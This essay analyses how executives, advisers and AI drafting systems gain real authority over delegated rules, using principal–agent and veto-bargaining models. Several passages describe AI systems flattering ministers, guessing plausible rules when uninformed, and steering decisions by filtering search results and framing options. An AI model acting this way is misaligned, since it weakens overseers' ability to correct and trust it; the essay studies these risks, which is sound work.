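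Rosa thinks democratic decision-making cannot keep pace with markets and technology, so governments that once hoped to direct change increasingly react to it.

Few people deny that technology has sped up, but it is harder to show that this has shifted power. In the research proposal *SLOMODEMO*, the political scientist Kees van Kersbergen complains that acceleration theory lacks causal and empirical precision. Scheuerman accepts that only systematic research could show whether acceleration has strengthened executives.

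The second premise confuses how often rules need revising with how quickly each revision must be made. If rules on drivers' breaks go out of date after five years instead of 20, the department has to revise them four times as often, but each revision can still wait a month for a vote. President Franklin Roosevelt rejected amending the constitution to support his New Deal because he thought the country did not have "the luxury of twenty-year lags". That is a fair complaint about the American amendment procedure, but it does not justify avoiding a vote that Congress could hold next month.

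Executives may also create the hurry themselves. Scheuerman warns that they have much to gain from using, or even inventing, crises. They can also set short deadlines, as the Department of Transportation did for its drafts. In *The 30-Day problem*, Enow, a public policy student, reports that in January 2026 the Pentagon required its staff to deploy the latest AI models within 30 days of public release. Enow argues that slower democratic procedures often reveal risks that a rushed government overlooks, and cites the European Union's long debate over its AI Act. The example shows that a slow process can produce a detailed law, but not that a faster one would have missed the same risks.

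Scheuerman himself questions the contrast between slow legislatures and quick executives. Early theorists of deliberation lived when representatives had to travel far to meet and news could take weeks to arrive. Modern legislators can exchange views instantly, though they still need time to think. Alexander Hamilton praised a single chief executive for "decision, activity, secrecy, and dispatch", but a modern executive consists of many departments that often compete, and even dictatorships can be slow. In *Time and the Separation of Powers*, Scheuerman (2024) returns to the assumptions about time behind the division of government into branches.

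AI could make Hamilton's description more accurate. If software does work that used to pass through hundreds of officials, a president or minister may be able to act quickly. Raieste (2026), in *What AI and cyberocracy mean for democratic government*, argues that governments can now make some decisions in minutes that used to take weeks, while democratic procedures have not sped up to match. Power may then drift towards the executive without anyone intending it. Raieste works for Nortal, a company that sells digital systems to governments, and gives no example of this drift. The article usefully points out that governments build up their data systems through many small, sensible choices and then find them hard to change, so a parliament might repeal a rule in a day but wait years for the department to replace the software that applies it.

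### How far legislatures can keep up

US law already limits how fast the government can act, since agencies normally have to wait for public comments and be ready to defend their rules in court. These safeguards are weakest when the government says it has no time. Rozenshtein notes that American courts usually defer to presidents in emergencies, although the Supreme Court did not always do so after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

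Minimum waiting times also do little to help a committee keep up with the volume of measures. Suppose the committee that can read 20 measures a week has 40 days to object to each one instead of a week. If 80 arrive every week, about 457 are open to objection at any time, and the committee can read about 114 in 40 days, which is still only a quarter. The extra time helps mainly because businesses, campaigners and journalists can find the faulty measures and tell the committee which ones to read.

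Legislatures can act fast when they have to. Congress voted to authorise military force three days after the 2001 attacks. But that authorisation was still in effect two decades later, and presidents have relied on it for operations on several continents. A legislature that acts in a hurry can easily grant broad permission and leave the details to the executive, which is close to what Scheuerman feared. One quick vote also doesn't show that Congress could examine 80 rules a week.

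Legislatures can also use AI to read faster. If 16 measures arrive each week and AI lets the department write four times as many, the committee will face 64. If the committee can still read only 20 a week, it will read less than a third of them. If AI also quadruples the number it can read, to 80, it can read them all. It will then find about three serious faults a week, up from fewer than one, and its members will have to debate each one and decide whether to object.

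## Formal authority and real authority

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. A committee that lets 60 rules a week become law unread still has the right to reject each of them, but it has lost most of its influence over what the rules contain. Aghion and Tirole note that a country's president really controls only a small number of the executive branch's decisions. They take the idea from the sociologist Max Weber, who observed that officials own none of the state's property but can largely control how the state runs.

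Aghion and Tirole wrote mainly about companies, but their model also fits a minister and an adviser. In the model, the adviser can end up with most of the control without breaking a rule or deceiving anyone.

### How an adviser comes to decide

Suppose a transport minister has to choose a rule to stop lorry drivers from driving while tired. There are several options, and they all look alike until somebody studies them. One would suit the minister best and another might suit the adviser best, perhaps because it is easier to administer. At least one would be so bad that nobody who knew nothing about the options would pick one at random. The minister can also do nothing, which counts as zero. The model then needs three numbers:

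- E is the probability that the minister learns what every option would do.
- e is the probability that the adviser learns this.
- α (alpha) measures congruence, or how far the two want the same thing. If α is 0.7, the adviser's favourite option is on average worth 70% as much to the minister as the minister's own favourite.

A minister who has learned about the options picks their own favourite, whatever the adviser recommends. If only the adviser has learned about them, the minister accepts the adviser's proposal. This happens in (1 − E)e of cases, and in those cases the adviser has real authority. If neither knows anything, nothing happens. If the minister's favourite option is worth B, the minister can expect each decision to bring

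EB + (1 − E)eαB,

before subtracting the cost of the time spent studying it.

The minister who signs without studying the options is acting sensibly. The adviser's proposal is worth more than doing nothing as long as α is above zero, and picking a different option without studying it might turn out much worse.

Even then, the right to refuse can be useful. Aghion and Tirole add in a footnote that some options may leave the minister worse off than doing nothing. If the adviser has evidence that the minister can easily verify, the minister can refuse to sign until the adviser has ruled those options out, though the adviser still chooses among the rest. This does not work if the minister has only the adviser's word.

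### From 50 decisions to 500

Suppose that e is 0.9, α is 0.7, and the minister's favourite option is worth 1 in every decision. A minister with 50 decisions a year has a 60% chance of being informed about each. If the same minister takes on 500 decisions a year, the chance falls to 6%.

| | 50 decisions (E = 0.6) | 500 decisions (E = 0.06) |
|---|---|---|
| Minister decides | 30 | 30 |
| Adviser decides | 18 (36%) | 423 (about 85%) |
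| Nobody decides | 2 | 47 |
| Minister's total benefit | 30 + 18 × 0.7 = 42.6 | 30 + 423 × 0.7 = 326.1 |

The minister works as hard as before and still personally decides 30 measures. In the model, a measure the minister has studied is worth 1, while one left to the adviser is worth 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 on average, so studying one more measure gains 0.37. That gain is the same whether there are 50 measures or 500, so studying a thirty-first is still not worth the minister's time.

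The minister's share of the decisions has fallen from 60% to 6%, but the total benefit has risen more than sevenfold. A minister who refused the extra work would keep more control but achieve less. Ministers may therefore give up real authority willingly.

The gain depends on α being positive. If the adviser's choices did slight harm on average (α = −0.1), the minister's total from the 500 decisions would be −12.3, but a minister who wrongly believed that α was 0.7 would keep signing. Studying 30 of the measures gives some protection, because the minister can judge from them how good the adviser's proposals are. That protection is weaker if the adviser takes more care over the measures that ministers usually read.

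The table also covers only the minister. Suppose a member of parliament picks one of the year's new rules at random and asks the minister to explain it. With 50 decisions, 48 rules came into force and the minister studied 30 of them, so the chance of an informed answer is 62.5%. With 500 decisions, 453 rules came into force and the minister still studied only 30, so the chance is less than 7%. The extra rules benefit the minister but leave parliament with worse explanations.

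Aghion and Tirole mention a growing view among legal scholars that company directors should be more liable when they oversee fewer activities, because they have more real authority. Applied to ministers, this principle would be fair in any single case, but it would let ministers reduce their responsibility for each rule by approving more rules.

### Deadlines, reversals and signs of control

Urgency has a similar effect to overload. In another version of the model, the minister starts investigating only when the proposal arrives, and each day of delay reduces the benefit of the new rule. A minister with less time investigates more superficially, and one who trusts the adviser enough signs at once. An adviser whose proposal the minister would dislike may therefore want to submit it late. Aghion and Tirole suggest that lateness could be a reason to look closely.

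Sometimes the adviser can act without prior approval, and the minister can only reverse the decision afterwards, at a cost. Suppose it would cost £5 million to withdraw a rule on drivers' breaks once haulage firms have rewritten their timetables. The minister would withdraw the rule if it was £10 million worse than the best alternative, but keep it if it was £2 million worse. A disapproval procedure can work like this when rules take effect before members of parliament review them. Members can still correct large mistakes, but they have little reason to correct a mistake that costs less than reversing it would.

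Real authority is hard to identify from outside. One measure is how often the minister overrules the adviser, but advisers may not make proposals they expect the minister to refuse. Aghion and Tirole also suggest asking whom the decisions benefit and whose favour people in the organisation seek. If haulage lobbyists stopped asking to meet the minister and started asking to meet the team that configures the department's drafting software, that would be a strong sign that real authority had moved away from the minister.

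### When the adviser is an AI system

In Aghion and Tirole's model, an adviser has to make an effort to learn anything. Checking by the minister reduces that effort, because it makes the minister more likely to overrule the result. They conclude that an organisation should always be somewhat overloaded, because a busy superior can credibly promise not to interfere.

*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) adapts the model to include an AI that has no effort cost beyond the fixed cost of developing it. A minister could check every proposal, and reject some, without reducing the AI's effort, so the argument for leaving the adviser alone no longer applies.

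It still applies to the civil servants who work alongside the system. Athey and her co-authors ask whether people will "fall asleep at the wheel" when an AI predicts well. In their model, the AI identifies the principal's best option with some probability, and human staff make less effort as that probability rises. If α = 0.7 in one of their examples, then without the AI the staff always learn what the options would do, and the minister gets 0.7 per decision. With an AI that finds the best option half the time and has the final say, the staff learn this only half the time. The minister then gets 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.675, slightly less than without the AI. The minister gains only if the AI finds the best option more than 57% of the time.

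The original model also assumes that an adviser who has learned nothing will admit it and recommend doing nothing, because a blind guess might turn out badly for the adviser too. A language model has no career to protect, so if an official asks it for a rule, it may write a plausible one even if it has learned nothing useful. The 47 cases in which nobody decided could then become 47 guesses. If each guess did as much harm as a good rule does good, the minister's total would fall from 326.1 to 279.1. Taking on 500 decisions would still be worthwhile unless a bad guess did more than six times as much harm as a good rule did good. Some rules could do that much harm, but most probably would not.

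Ministers also have less influence over an AI system's congruence with their aims than over that of their subordinates. Aghion and Tirole note that superiors can bring subordinates' aims closer to their own through recruitment, training and careers, but outside companies do most of the training of AI systems. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) observes that the principal has the stronger bargaining position in the standard theory, whereas governments often depend on vendors and on standard products they cannot easily alter. Most such systems are also too opaque for a minister to see how they reached a recommendation.

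An AI system may also agree with the minister too readily. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns that sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, may make a system reluctant to challenge or reject a request. In the original model, the danger is that advisers push their own favourite option. A sycophantic system would instead push the minister's, even against the evidence. The minister would think α was close to 1 and might never learn that a better option existed.

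Aghion and Tirole treat the subordinates' tasks as independent of each other. If dozens of civil servants made the 423 decisions, they would err in different directions. One AI system might underestimate the costs to small firms in all 423. The decisions could be just as good on average, but the errors would always hurt small firms. But a consistent error is easier to spot, since anyone who checked how a few dozen of the rules affect small firms would probably notice it.

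AI could also help the minister by summarising measures. If summaries let the minister study measures ten times as fast, the minister could study 300 instead of 30, and E would return to 0.6. But the model assumes that an informed minister knows about every option, including those the adviser would rather not mention, while a minister who reads a summary of three options learns about only those three. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), which applies Aghion and Tirole's distinction to AI in organisations, points out that a system can acquire real authority by proposing the options and framing the trade-offs, even if managers keep formal sign-off. To restore the minister's control, the summaries would have to come from a source other than the system that wrote the proposals.

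### The Chancellor Trap

Niu (2026), in *The Chancellor Trap*, argues that the officials who handled a Chinese emperor's paperwork could come to govern in his place while he remained legally supreme. Niu expects AI systems that search, summarise and draft to acquire power in the same ways, and describes three of these ways, each with a historical case.

**Penalising dissent.** Zhao Gao, chancellor of the Qin dynasty in the third century BC, brought a deer to court and told the emperor it was a horse. The emperor laughed and asked the officials around him. Some said nothing, some agreed that it was a horse, and some said it was a deer. Zhao Gao later prosecuted those who had called it a deer, and the officials then feared him. The emperor could recognise a deer himself, but he no longer had officials who would contradict the chancellor on matters he couldn't check.

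Niu compares this to training language models on human ratings, which can reward a model for agreeing with users. The comparison is loose, because a model's flattery does not make other people afraid to speak. The SweetREX tool is a closer but much milder example, because its instructions made objecting to a deletion more work than accepting it.

After a major rebellion in the eighth century, the Tang emperors bypassed the slow civil service and used palace eunuchs to get military orders to their commanders quickly. The eunuchs began as messengers and later gained the power to decide which reports the emperor saw first. This let them influence his decisions without falsifying anything. If a report of famine reached the emperor after he had approved a military campaign, it could not affect that decision.

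Many AI systems use a search step that has a similar effect. The software turns the user's question and each document into lists of numbers, measures how close they are, and gives the language model only the closest few documents. Suppose the transport minister asks whether longer breaks would make drivers less tired. A report on the shortage of lorry parks might matter a lot, because drivers cannot rest if they have nowhere to stop. If it never mentions tiredness, the software may rank it too low to include, and the minister will not know it exists. One remedy Niu proposes is to record what the search left out.

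**Writing the default draft.** In 1380 the first Ming emperor abolished the post of prime minister to hold all executive power himself. The paperwork was far too much for one person, so the court created a secretariat that attached a slip with a suggested reply to each document. Only the emperor could approve a reply, in vermilion ink. According to the dynasty's official history, he approved whatever the secretaries proposed. He could approve a slip with a stroke of the brush, but had to work out another answer if he rejected it.

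Whoever writes a draft can have real authority even over a minister who understands the subject. Suppose the minister knows that the draft is worth 0.7 and that a better rule would be worth 1. If writing the better rule would take more work than the extra 0.3 is worth, the minister will sign the draft anyway. In Aghion and Tirole's model this cannot happen, because informed ministers always get their favourite option. Penalising dissent and routing information take effect earlier, by making the minister less likely to understand the subject at all.

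Niu agrees with Aghion and Tirole that rulers often willingly accept this dependence because they could not otherwise cope with the volume of work. Niu chose the Chinese cases because each clearly isolates one mechanism, so they show how advisers can gain power in this way but not how often they do. Emperors also lacked some of the help that elected politicians have. An opposition party or a newspaper, for example, has good reason to publish the report on lorry parks that a minister's own system left out. They are less helpful if they use the same search software as the minister, or if there are too many rules for them to keep track of.

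### Safer states and quieter ones

Niu also looks for evidence of the trap in statistics from ten advanced industrial democracies between 2016 and 2024. If digital administration absorbs problems before the public hears of them, countries that put more of their services online should have fewer publicly known AI failures. For each country and year, Niu records whether the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, contains any incident. Niu then compares this with the country's score for online government services in the previous year, from a United Nations index, which gives 80 observations.

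The coefficient is −1.004, with a standard error of 0.498. The index runs from 0 to 1, so when a country's score rose by 0.1, the probability of any recorded incident in the following year was about ten percentage points lower. The p-value is below 0.10 but above the usual threshold of 0.05. A logit model, which is designed for yes-or-no outcomes, also shows a negative relationship, and that result is significant at the 0.05 level. But the model can use only countries that had incidents in some years and none in others, which leaves six countries and 48 observations.

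There are other reasons for caution. The United Nations publishes the index every two years, so about half the annual scores cannot be new measurements. The database also includes failures of private companies' AI systems, which a government's online services may neither cause nor conceal. Niu reports that online services had no clear effect on the number of incidents once at least one had become public, and takes this as a sign that the services affect whether any failures become public. But that analysis also uses 80 observations, so it appears to include years with no recorded incidents.

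Even a much larger study of this kind could not settle the question, because the number of recorded failures depends both on how many occur and on how many become public. Suppose one country has two AI failures a year and newspapers report both, while another has 20 and newspapers report two. The database would show two a year for each. If the first country's score for online services rose and its recorded failures then fell to zero, its systems might have improved, or its officials might have become better at settling complaints quietly.

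Niu accepts this and calls it "observational equivalence". Niu cites Australia's Robodebt scheme and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, where harm built up for a long time in highly digital states. These cases show that serious failures can go unnoticed during a quiet period, but not how often this happens. Measuring that would require counting failures without waiting for complaints, for example by examining a random sample of decisions. McCubbins and Schwartz call this kind of active search "police-patrol" oversight, and it would be needed here because "fire-alarm" oversight, which relies on complaints, may be missing failures.

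### Control as a feedback loop

Both accounts so far concern who decides each measure. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, ask whether people can get the results they want. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them.

One of their examples is a thermostat. Someone sets a temperature, and the device measures the room, decides whether it needs heat, switches the heating on or off, and measures again. Control fails if any part of this loop (sensing, deciding or intervening) fails. It also fails if the system cannot handle what happens around it, as when a heater is too weak for a blizzard. Control also requires that the person can change the goal and that the parts of the system do not work against each other.

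By this standard, a minister who studies only 30 of 500 measures might still be in control. Chin and colleagues compare such cases to a shepherd who uses a dog to move a flock without directing every sheep. Suppose the minister wants to cut crashes caused by tiredness by a fifth. With reliable crash figures and the power to change the rules or switch off the software when the figures get worse, the minister might achieve this without reading any of the rules. The adviser would have real authority over the length of drivers' breaks, while the minister would control the number of crashes. Chin and colleagues say one always has to ask who is in control and at what level.

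The loop can still fail if measurement is too slow. Suppose the software resets the length of breaks every month, but reliable crash figures come out once a year. By the time the minister sees them, drivers will have worked under 12 different rules, and it will be hard to tell which rules helped. Elections have the same weakness, since voters' opinions change continuously but voters can act on them only every few years. The loop can also fail if the figures come from the software that sets the rules, because the software could control what the minister learns, as the Tang eunuchs did with the emperor.

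Unlike Aghion and Tirole, Chin and colleagues allow for cases in which one side loses control and nobody gains it. They mention two booksellers on Amazon whose pricing programs reacted to each other until a book cost more than $23 million. Neither seller wanted that price, and nobody could sell the book. Two departments could get into a similar spiral if each had software that adjusted its rules in response to the other's. Anyone looking for the official or adviser who had taken over would not find one.

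A legislature could limit this danger by setting bounds, such as a law that drivers' breaks must last between 30 and 45 minutes. Chin and colleagues warn that such limits reduce a system's ability to respond to events. Under the break law, the software could not order hour-long breaks during a heatwave, even if the legislature would have wanted them. Wider bounds would give the software more room to respond, but the legislature would then have to rely more on checking the results.

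However, good results do not answer every question a minister may face. A driver who loses wages because of a particular rule will want to know why the government chose it, and falling crash figures do not explain that. Even a minister who controls the crash rate may have to get the reason from the software.

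## What the right to say no is worth

Legislators who have lost real authority over most rules can usually still veto them, so they can stop or undo a rule but cannot write a different one. The value of a veto depends on what happens after it is used and who must agree to it.

### Stopping, writing and paying

Montesquieu called this kind of power the *faculté d'empêcher*, the power to prevent. *La doctrine publiciste française et la faculté d'empêcher* (2004) quotes his definition of it as the right to annul a resolution taken by someone else. Some vetoes are final, such as those of the UN Security Council's permanent members, but two-thirds of both houses of Congress can override a US president's veto. Most vetoes apply to a whole measure, although Brazil's president can strike out parts of a bill.

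A member of parliament who can amend a rule on lorry drivers' breaks can change the required break from 30 minutes to 40. A member who can propose rules can introduce one the department doesn't want. A member who can only veto must choose between the department's 30 minutes and whatever applies if the rule fails.

A legislature can also stop an activity simply by not voting funds for it. *Delegation Running Ratchet*, a Texas Law Review essay on how Congress loses power to presidents, points out that a president cannot use the veto to obtain more money than Congress has granted. But withholding money does little against powers that raise revenue, such as tariffs, or against agencies that live on fees. It is also a clumsy way to stop a single rule, which may cost the government almost nothing to apply once software applies it.

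### A proposer facing a veto

The standard model of a veto comes from Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*. In their model of local referendums, officials who want to spend as much as possible propose a budget, and voters can only say yes or no. If voters say no, spending goes to a fallback level fixed by law. The officials therefore don't need to offer the budget voters want most. They propose the largest one that a majority likes at least as well as the fallback.

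The same reasoning applies to a president and a legislature. Suppose every possible rule on some subject lies on a line from 0 to 10, and everyone prefers rules closer to their ideal. The president's ideal is 1, the legislative majority's is 5, and the fallback is 6. Under prior approval, the president's rule has no effect until the majority votes for it. The fallback is 1 away from the majority's ideal, so the majority will accept anything from 4 to 6, and the president proposes 4. In general, the far end of the acceptable range is twice the veto-holder's ideal minus the fallback, here 2 × 5 − 6 = 4.

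The veto has stopped the president from getting 1. But the majority is no better off than if there had been no new rule, because 4 and 6 are equally far from 5. If the majority could amend the proposal, it would change it to 5. The president would still prefer 5 to 6 and would have no reason to withdraw the proposal.

In *The Setter Model*, Rosenthal (2012) concedes that the model puts "enormous, restrictive structure on the political process". One restriction is that the proposer makes only one offer. In *Models of Vetoes and Veto Bargaining*, a review of the research, Cameron and McCarty (2004) say this matters less than it seems. If both sides know each other's preferences, a majority that refuses 4 today will be offered 4 again tomorrow.

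### When the measure takes effect first

Now suppose the president can put the rule into effect without asking. The majority passes a bill to repeal it and return to 6, and the president vetoes the bill. The member whose vote would complete a two-thirds majority has an ideal of 3, which is 2 away from the president's rule at 1 and 3 away from the old policy at 6. That member upholds the veto, and the rule stands at 1.

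Nobody's preferences have changed. The president needed the majority's agreement under prior approval, but now the majority has to act, and it needs the member at 3 to do so.

The outcome is less extreme if the legislature can pass a replacement law as well as a repeal. It could replace a rule at 1 with a law just below 5, which the member at 3 would narrowly prefer. A president who foresaw this would set the rule at 3, because that member would prefer it to any replacement. *Unilateral Action and Presidential Power* (Moe and Howell 1999) presents a model in which the president also stops at the override member's ideal.

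| Procedure | Policy | Distance from the majority's ideal |
|---|---|---|
| Legislature can amend the president's proposal | 5 | 0 |
| Prior approval, no amendments | 4 | 1 |
| President acts first, and a simple majority can annul the rule without the president's agreement | 4 | 1 |
| President acts first, and can veto a replacement law | 3 | 2 |
| President acts first, and can veto a repeal, with no replacement possible | 1 | 4 |

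Moe and Howell warn that their model overstates what Congress can do. A replacement law has to get through committees and two chambers, and opponents need to block it only once. Members also have hundreds of other issues to deal with. Moe and Howell cite an override rate of about 7% for presidential vetoes. They expect Congress to take no action on most issues most of the time, and a president who shares their view has little reason to stop at 3.

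The disapproval procedure in the third row of the table is as strong as prior approval, provided that the majority votes. American law used to contain dozens of these "legislative vetoes". For example, either house of Congress could overturn the attorney general's decision to suspend a person's deportation. The Supreme Court ruled such vetoes unconstitutional in *INS v. Chadha* in 1983, but left in place the attorney general's power to suspend deportations. The ruling moved American law from the third row to the fourth or fifth. Congress can still pass resolutions to reject an agency's rule or end a national emergency, but the president can veto them.

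The Supreme Court returned to the problem in *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026), holding that a law on economic emergencies does not authorise the president to impose tariffs. Justice Neil Gorsuch warned in a separate opinion that a power read into a doubtful statute "may prove almost impossible for Congress to retrieve" (quoted in Legal Planet's *Bring Back the Legislative Veto!!*, 2026). Congress can give a president power by a bare majority but may need two-thirds to override a veto and take it back. The law professor Vik Amar made the same argument in 1996, when a Democrat was in the White House, according to *The future of the Major Questions Doctrine* (Amar, 2026).

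Congress can avoid this by putting a time limit in the original law. The Trade Act of 1974 lets the president impose a surcharge on imports for up to 150 days. To keep it in place after that, the president again needs a majority in Congress, although importers will have paid the surcharge in the meantime.

### Measures the legislature cannot judge

So far the majority has known where each proposal lies. If it doesn't know and approves everything, the president will propose 1. If it refuses everything, policy stays at 6 even when the president would have offered 5, which both sides prefer to 6.

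*The Cherry-Picking Trap* (Ali, Mihm and Siga, 2026) works out what a sensible veto-holder should do in this position. In the model, the proposer privately sees several workable policies and puts one forward. In the main example, a policy worth x to the proposer is worth 2 − x to the veto-holder, and a refusal gives both 0. The value of x is random, with an average of 1. A policy picked at random would benefit both sides 86% of the time.

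But the proposer picks their favourite policy rather than one at random. With three policies to choose from, the favourite is worth 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 = 1.83 to the proposer on average, which leaves 0.17 for the veto-holder. With four, it is worth 2.08 on average, and the veto-holder loses 0.08. A veto-holder who can never evaluate a proposal should therefore approve it if the proposer had three options and refuse it if the proposer had four.

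Ali and colleagues then suppose that the proposer has eight options and that the veto-holder has a one-in-four chance of being able to evaluate the proposal. The risk of detection restrains the proposer, who puts forward an option that is good for both sides 84% of the time. The veto-holder still approves only 17% of the proposals they cannot evaluate, because approving more would tempt the proposer to cheat more often, and so only 34% of all proposals pass.

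Having the text does not remove this kind of suspicion. Ali and colleagues give the example of the Treaty of Versailles, which President Wilson negotiated without consulting senators and the US Senate rejected in 1919. Critics suspected that its clause on collective defence was a way to move authority from Congress to the executive.

An AI system that helps a department find more options could make legislators warier of whichever one the department proposes. In a version of the model where the proposer searches for policies over time, Ali and colleagues give a numerical example in which doubling the speed of the search cuts the proposer's gains by 44% and the veto-holder's by 35%. They call this a productivity paradox. The effect depends on the veto-holder realising how much choice the proposer had, which a busy committee may not.

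Asking for several options helps a veto-holder less than one might expect. When the proposer has at least eight policies and has to offer two of them, the approval rate falls to about a quarter. This is because the proposer can pair a good policy for a veto-holder who can tell the difference with a bad one for a veto-holder who cannot. With a very large number of policies, a veto-holder who cannot evaluate them should choose from the menu only if it contains at least 37% of them. By that standard, a department with 200 workable drafts would have to show a committee about 74. The menu still benefits the veto-holder on average, because one who can evaluate the options can take the good one.

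Giving the veto-holder more expertise works better, and up to a point it benefits the proposer too, because more proposals pass.

In Aghion and Tirole's model, by contrast, a minister who knows nothing about a proposal signs it, expecting the adviser's proposals to be good on average. Ali and colleagues' veto-holder takes into account how the proposer chose what to propose. The procedure also matters. Refusing takes no effort in *The Cherry-Picking Trap*, which is roughly true under prior approval, where a suspicious legislature can simply not vote. Under a disapproval procedure, it has to find time to object. An uninformed legislature is therefore likely to block good measures under prior approval and let bad ones through under a disapproval procedure.

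### When refusing becomes expensive

The worse off a veto-holder would be after refusing, the more a proposer can gain. Romer and Rosenthal illustrate this with a highway department that wants to replace an old bridge and needs voters to approve the cost. In their model, the worse the old bridge is, the more the department can spend, even though by ordinary cost-benefit reasoning the best size for the new bridge does not depend on the state of the old one. If the old bridge is bad enough, voters will approve a new one even though all of them would have preferred something cheaper.

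Suppose a department has already installed software that can apply only the president's new rule. Going back to the old rule would cause delays and errors as bad for the majority as moving 2 points further from its ideal. Refusal used to leave the majority 1 point from its ideal, but now it is as bad as being 3 points away. Under prior approval, the president can therefore propose 2 instead of 4. If the delays and errors were as bad as moving 3 points, the president could propose 1, and the majority would vote for it.

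Romer and Rosenthal assume that the law sets the fallback and that the proposer cannot change it. A department that runs its own software can change the fallback, for example by reassigning the staff who knew the old procedure. Even if it does this only to save money, the majority's position will be just as weak.

Expiry dates can have the same effect. In the 1970s Congress considered bills requiring it to review federal programmes from zero at least every five years. Romer and Rosenthal predicted that this could strengthen the agencies. Few members would let national defence lapse, so a committee swamped with reviews might approve whatever the defence department asked for. An expiry date helps a legislature that can do without the measure, as it probably can with an import surcharge. For programmes that must continue, Romer and Rosenthal recommend a fallback above zero.

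### Bundles and floods

A proposer can also combine a measure the majority would refuse with others the majority wants. Suppose a department proposes ten changes to the rules for lorry drivers. Nine are worth 1 point each to the majority, and the tenth is worth minus 5. If the majority could vote on each change separately, it would approve the nine and gain 9 points. If it has to accept or refuse all ten together, it will accept them and gain 4. It would still accept the package if the tenth change were almost twice as harmful.

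Large numbers of separate measures also weaken a veto. Suppose a simple majority can annul a rule, as in the third row of the table, and the legislature has time for only 20 such votes a week. Each rule concerns a different subject, but on every one the president's position is 1, the majority's is 5 and the fallback is 6.

If 30 rules arrive each week and the president sets them all at 4, the majority has no reason to annul any. Each rule is 3 points from the president's ideal of 1, for a total loss of 90. If the president sets them all at 1 instead, the majority annuls 20, which go back to 6. Each of those 20 is 5 points from the president's ideal, for a total loss of 100, and the other ten add no loss. The president therefore does better by setting them all at 4.

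If 80 rules arrive each week, the president loses 240 points by setting them all at 4, but still only 100 by setting them all at 1. The president therefore chooses 1, and 60 of the rules survive. Once 34 or more rules arrive each week, the president has no reason to take the legislature's wishes into account, even though the legislature vetoes as many rules as it can.

### Vetoes that leave no trace

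When a president proposes 4 because the majority would refuse 1, political scientists call it an anticipated reaction. Hamilton described the idea in *The Federalist 73* (1788). He expected the president's veto to have much of its effect without being used, because legislators who feared opposition would hold back.

If everyone knows everyone else's preferences, the proposer never makes an offer that the veto-holder will refuse. Cameron and McCarty conclude that nobody can infer the strength of a veto from how often its holder uses it. In the flood of rules, for example, the legislature that receives 30 rules a week annuls none and gets 4 every time, while the one that receives 80 annuls 20 and is left with 60 rules at 1.

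Refusals happen when the proposer misjudges the veto-holder. Suppose policy is now at 6, and the president, who wants it lower, thinks the majority's ideal might be either 5 or 5.5. If it is 5.5, the majority will accept nothing below 5, because 5 and 6 are equally far from 5.5. Proposing 5 is therefore safe. Compared with proposing 5, proposing 4 gains the president a point if the ideal is 5, but loses a point if it is 5.5, because the majority refuses and policy stays at 6. The president will take the risk if 5 seems more likely than 5.5, and will sometimes be refused.

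A majority at 5 can therefore benefit when the president is unsure what it will accept, because a cautious president will offer it exactly what it wants. A veto-holder can exploit this uncertainty by threatening a veto. In the models that Cameron and McCarty review, the proposer concedes more after a threat, even though some threats are bluffs. *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (2022) explains that a veto-holder who expects another offer may also refuse a proposal that is better than the fallback. A proposer who is unsure what will pass can offer several options at once, which *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (2020) studies.

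AI systems that predict how legislators will react could take away much of this advantage. The British government's Parlex is already meant to help ministers' teams make such predictions. If the predictions were good enough, a president or minister could start by offering the least that the majority will accept. The legislature would then refuse less often and get worse terms.

A majority's right to refuse a rule may also go unused because it has no effect. If the president can veto any repeal, the president sets the rule at 1 and the majority doesn't bother to vote. There are then no refusals on record, just as there are none when the president backs down to 4 in advance.

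Researchers can tell these cases apart by looking at what happens when the legislature changes. If an election moves the majority's ideal from 5 to 5.5, a president who needs the majority's approval has to move from 4 to 5, while one who does not can stay at 1. Researchers can also count how often measures go through against the majority's wishes. Comparing early drafts with final rules is less reliable, because officials who expect an objection may never write down the rule they prefer.

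### What makes a veto effective

People who object to a measure must be able to stop it without the agreement of its author or the author's allies. They also need to know both what the measure would do and what would apply if they refused it, so they can tell whether refusing would be an improvement.

The fallback has to stay tolerable until the vote. For an automated system, this could mean keeping the old procedure running, with staff who can operate it, until the legislature has approved the new one. Legislators also need to be able to reject one part of a package and keep the rest.

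Legislators need only enough time to make the proposer expect that going too far will usually fail, not enough to refuse every bad measure. In the example with the flood of rules, the president holds back as long as the legislature could annul at least 60% of them, because the president gains 3 points from a rule that survives at 1 and loses 2 from one that the majority annuls. The percentage needed will differ from case to case, but the percentage the legislature can annul will fall whenever the number of measures grows faster than its capacity to deal with them.

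Legislators must also want to refuse. Moe and Howell argue that members of Congress judge a president's order by what it does for their constituents, and seldom by whether it takes power from Congress. All of them might gain from defending Congress, but each has reason to leave that to others. A member from a liberal city may therefore support an order on civil rights that Congress never authorised. Changing the procedure will not make such a member object, but voters who disagree can hold the member responsible for the choice.

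## How often legislatures have used their vetoes over delegated rules

Legislatures in Britain, the European Union and the United States can stop delegated rules, but they seldom do. British MPs annulled six statutory instruments of the most common kind in the 75 years to April 2021. The European Parliament vetoed 13 measures between 2006 and 2016. By mid-2025 Congress had overturned 36 of the nearly 92,000 rules it had received under a 1996 law. A rarely used veto may still influence rules, because a rule-maker who expects an objection may give way beforehand. To judge that influence, it helps to know how many objections members raised, how many came to a vote, and how the rule-makers responded.

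### Debates after the deadline

About three-quarters of the statutory instruments that British ministers formally present to Parliament are "made negative", which means they remain law unless either House annuls them within 40 days. An MP who wants to annul one tables a motion called a prayer. Prayers have no fixed place in the timetable, so the government decides whether and when the Commons debates one, unless an opposition party gives up some of its own debating time.

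Under the present law, which dates from 1946, MPs annulled four made negative instruments in 1951, one in 1953 and one in 1979, and none after that, according to Fox and Fowler (2021) in *End-of-session SI debate spree highlights shortcomings of scrutiny process*. Both work for the Hansard Society, which researches Parliament.

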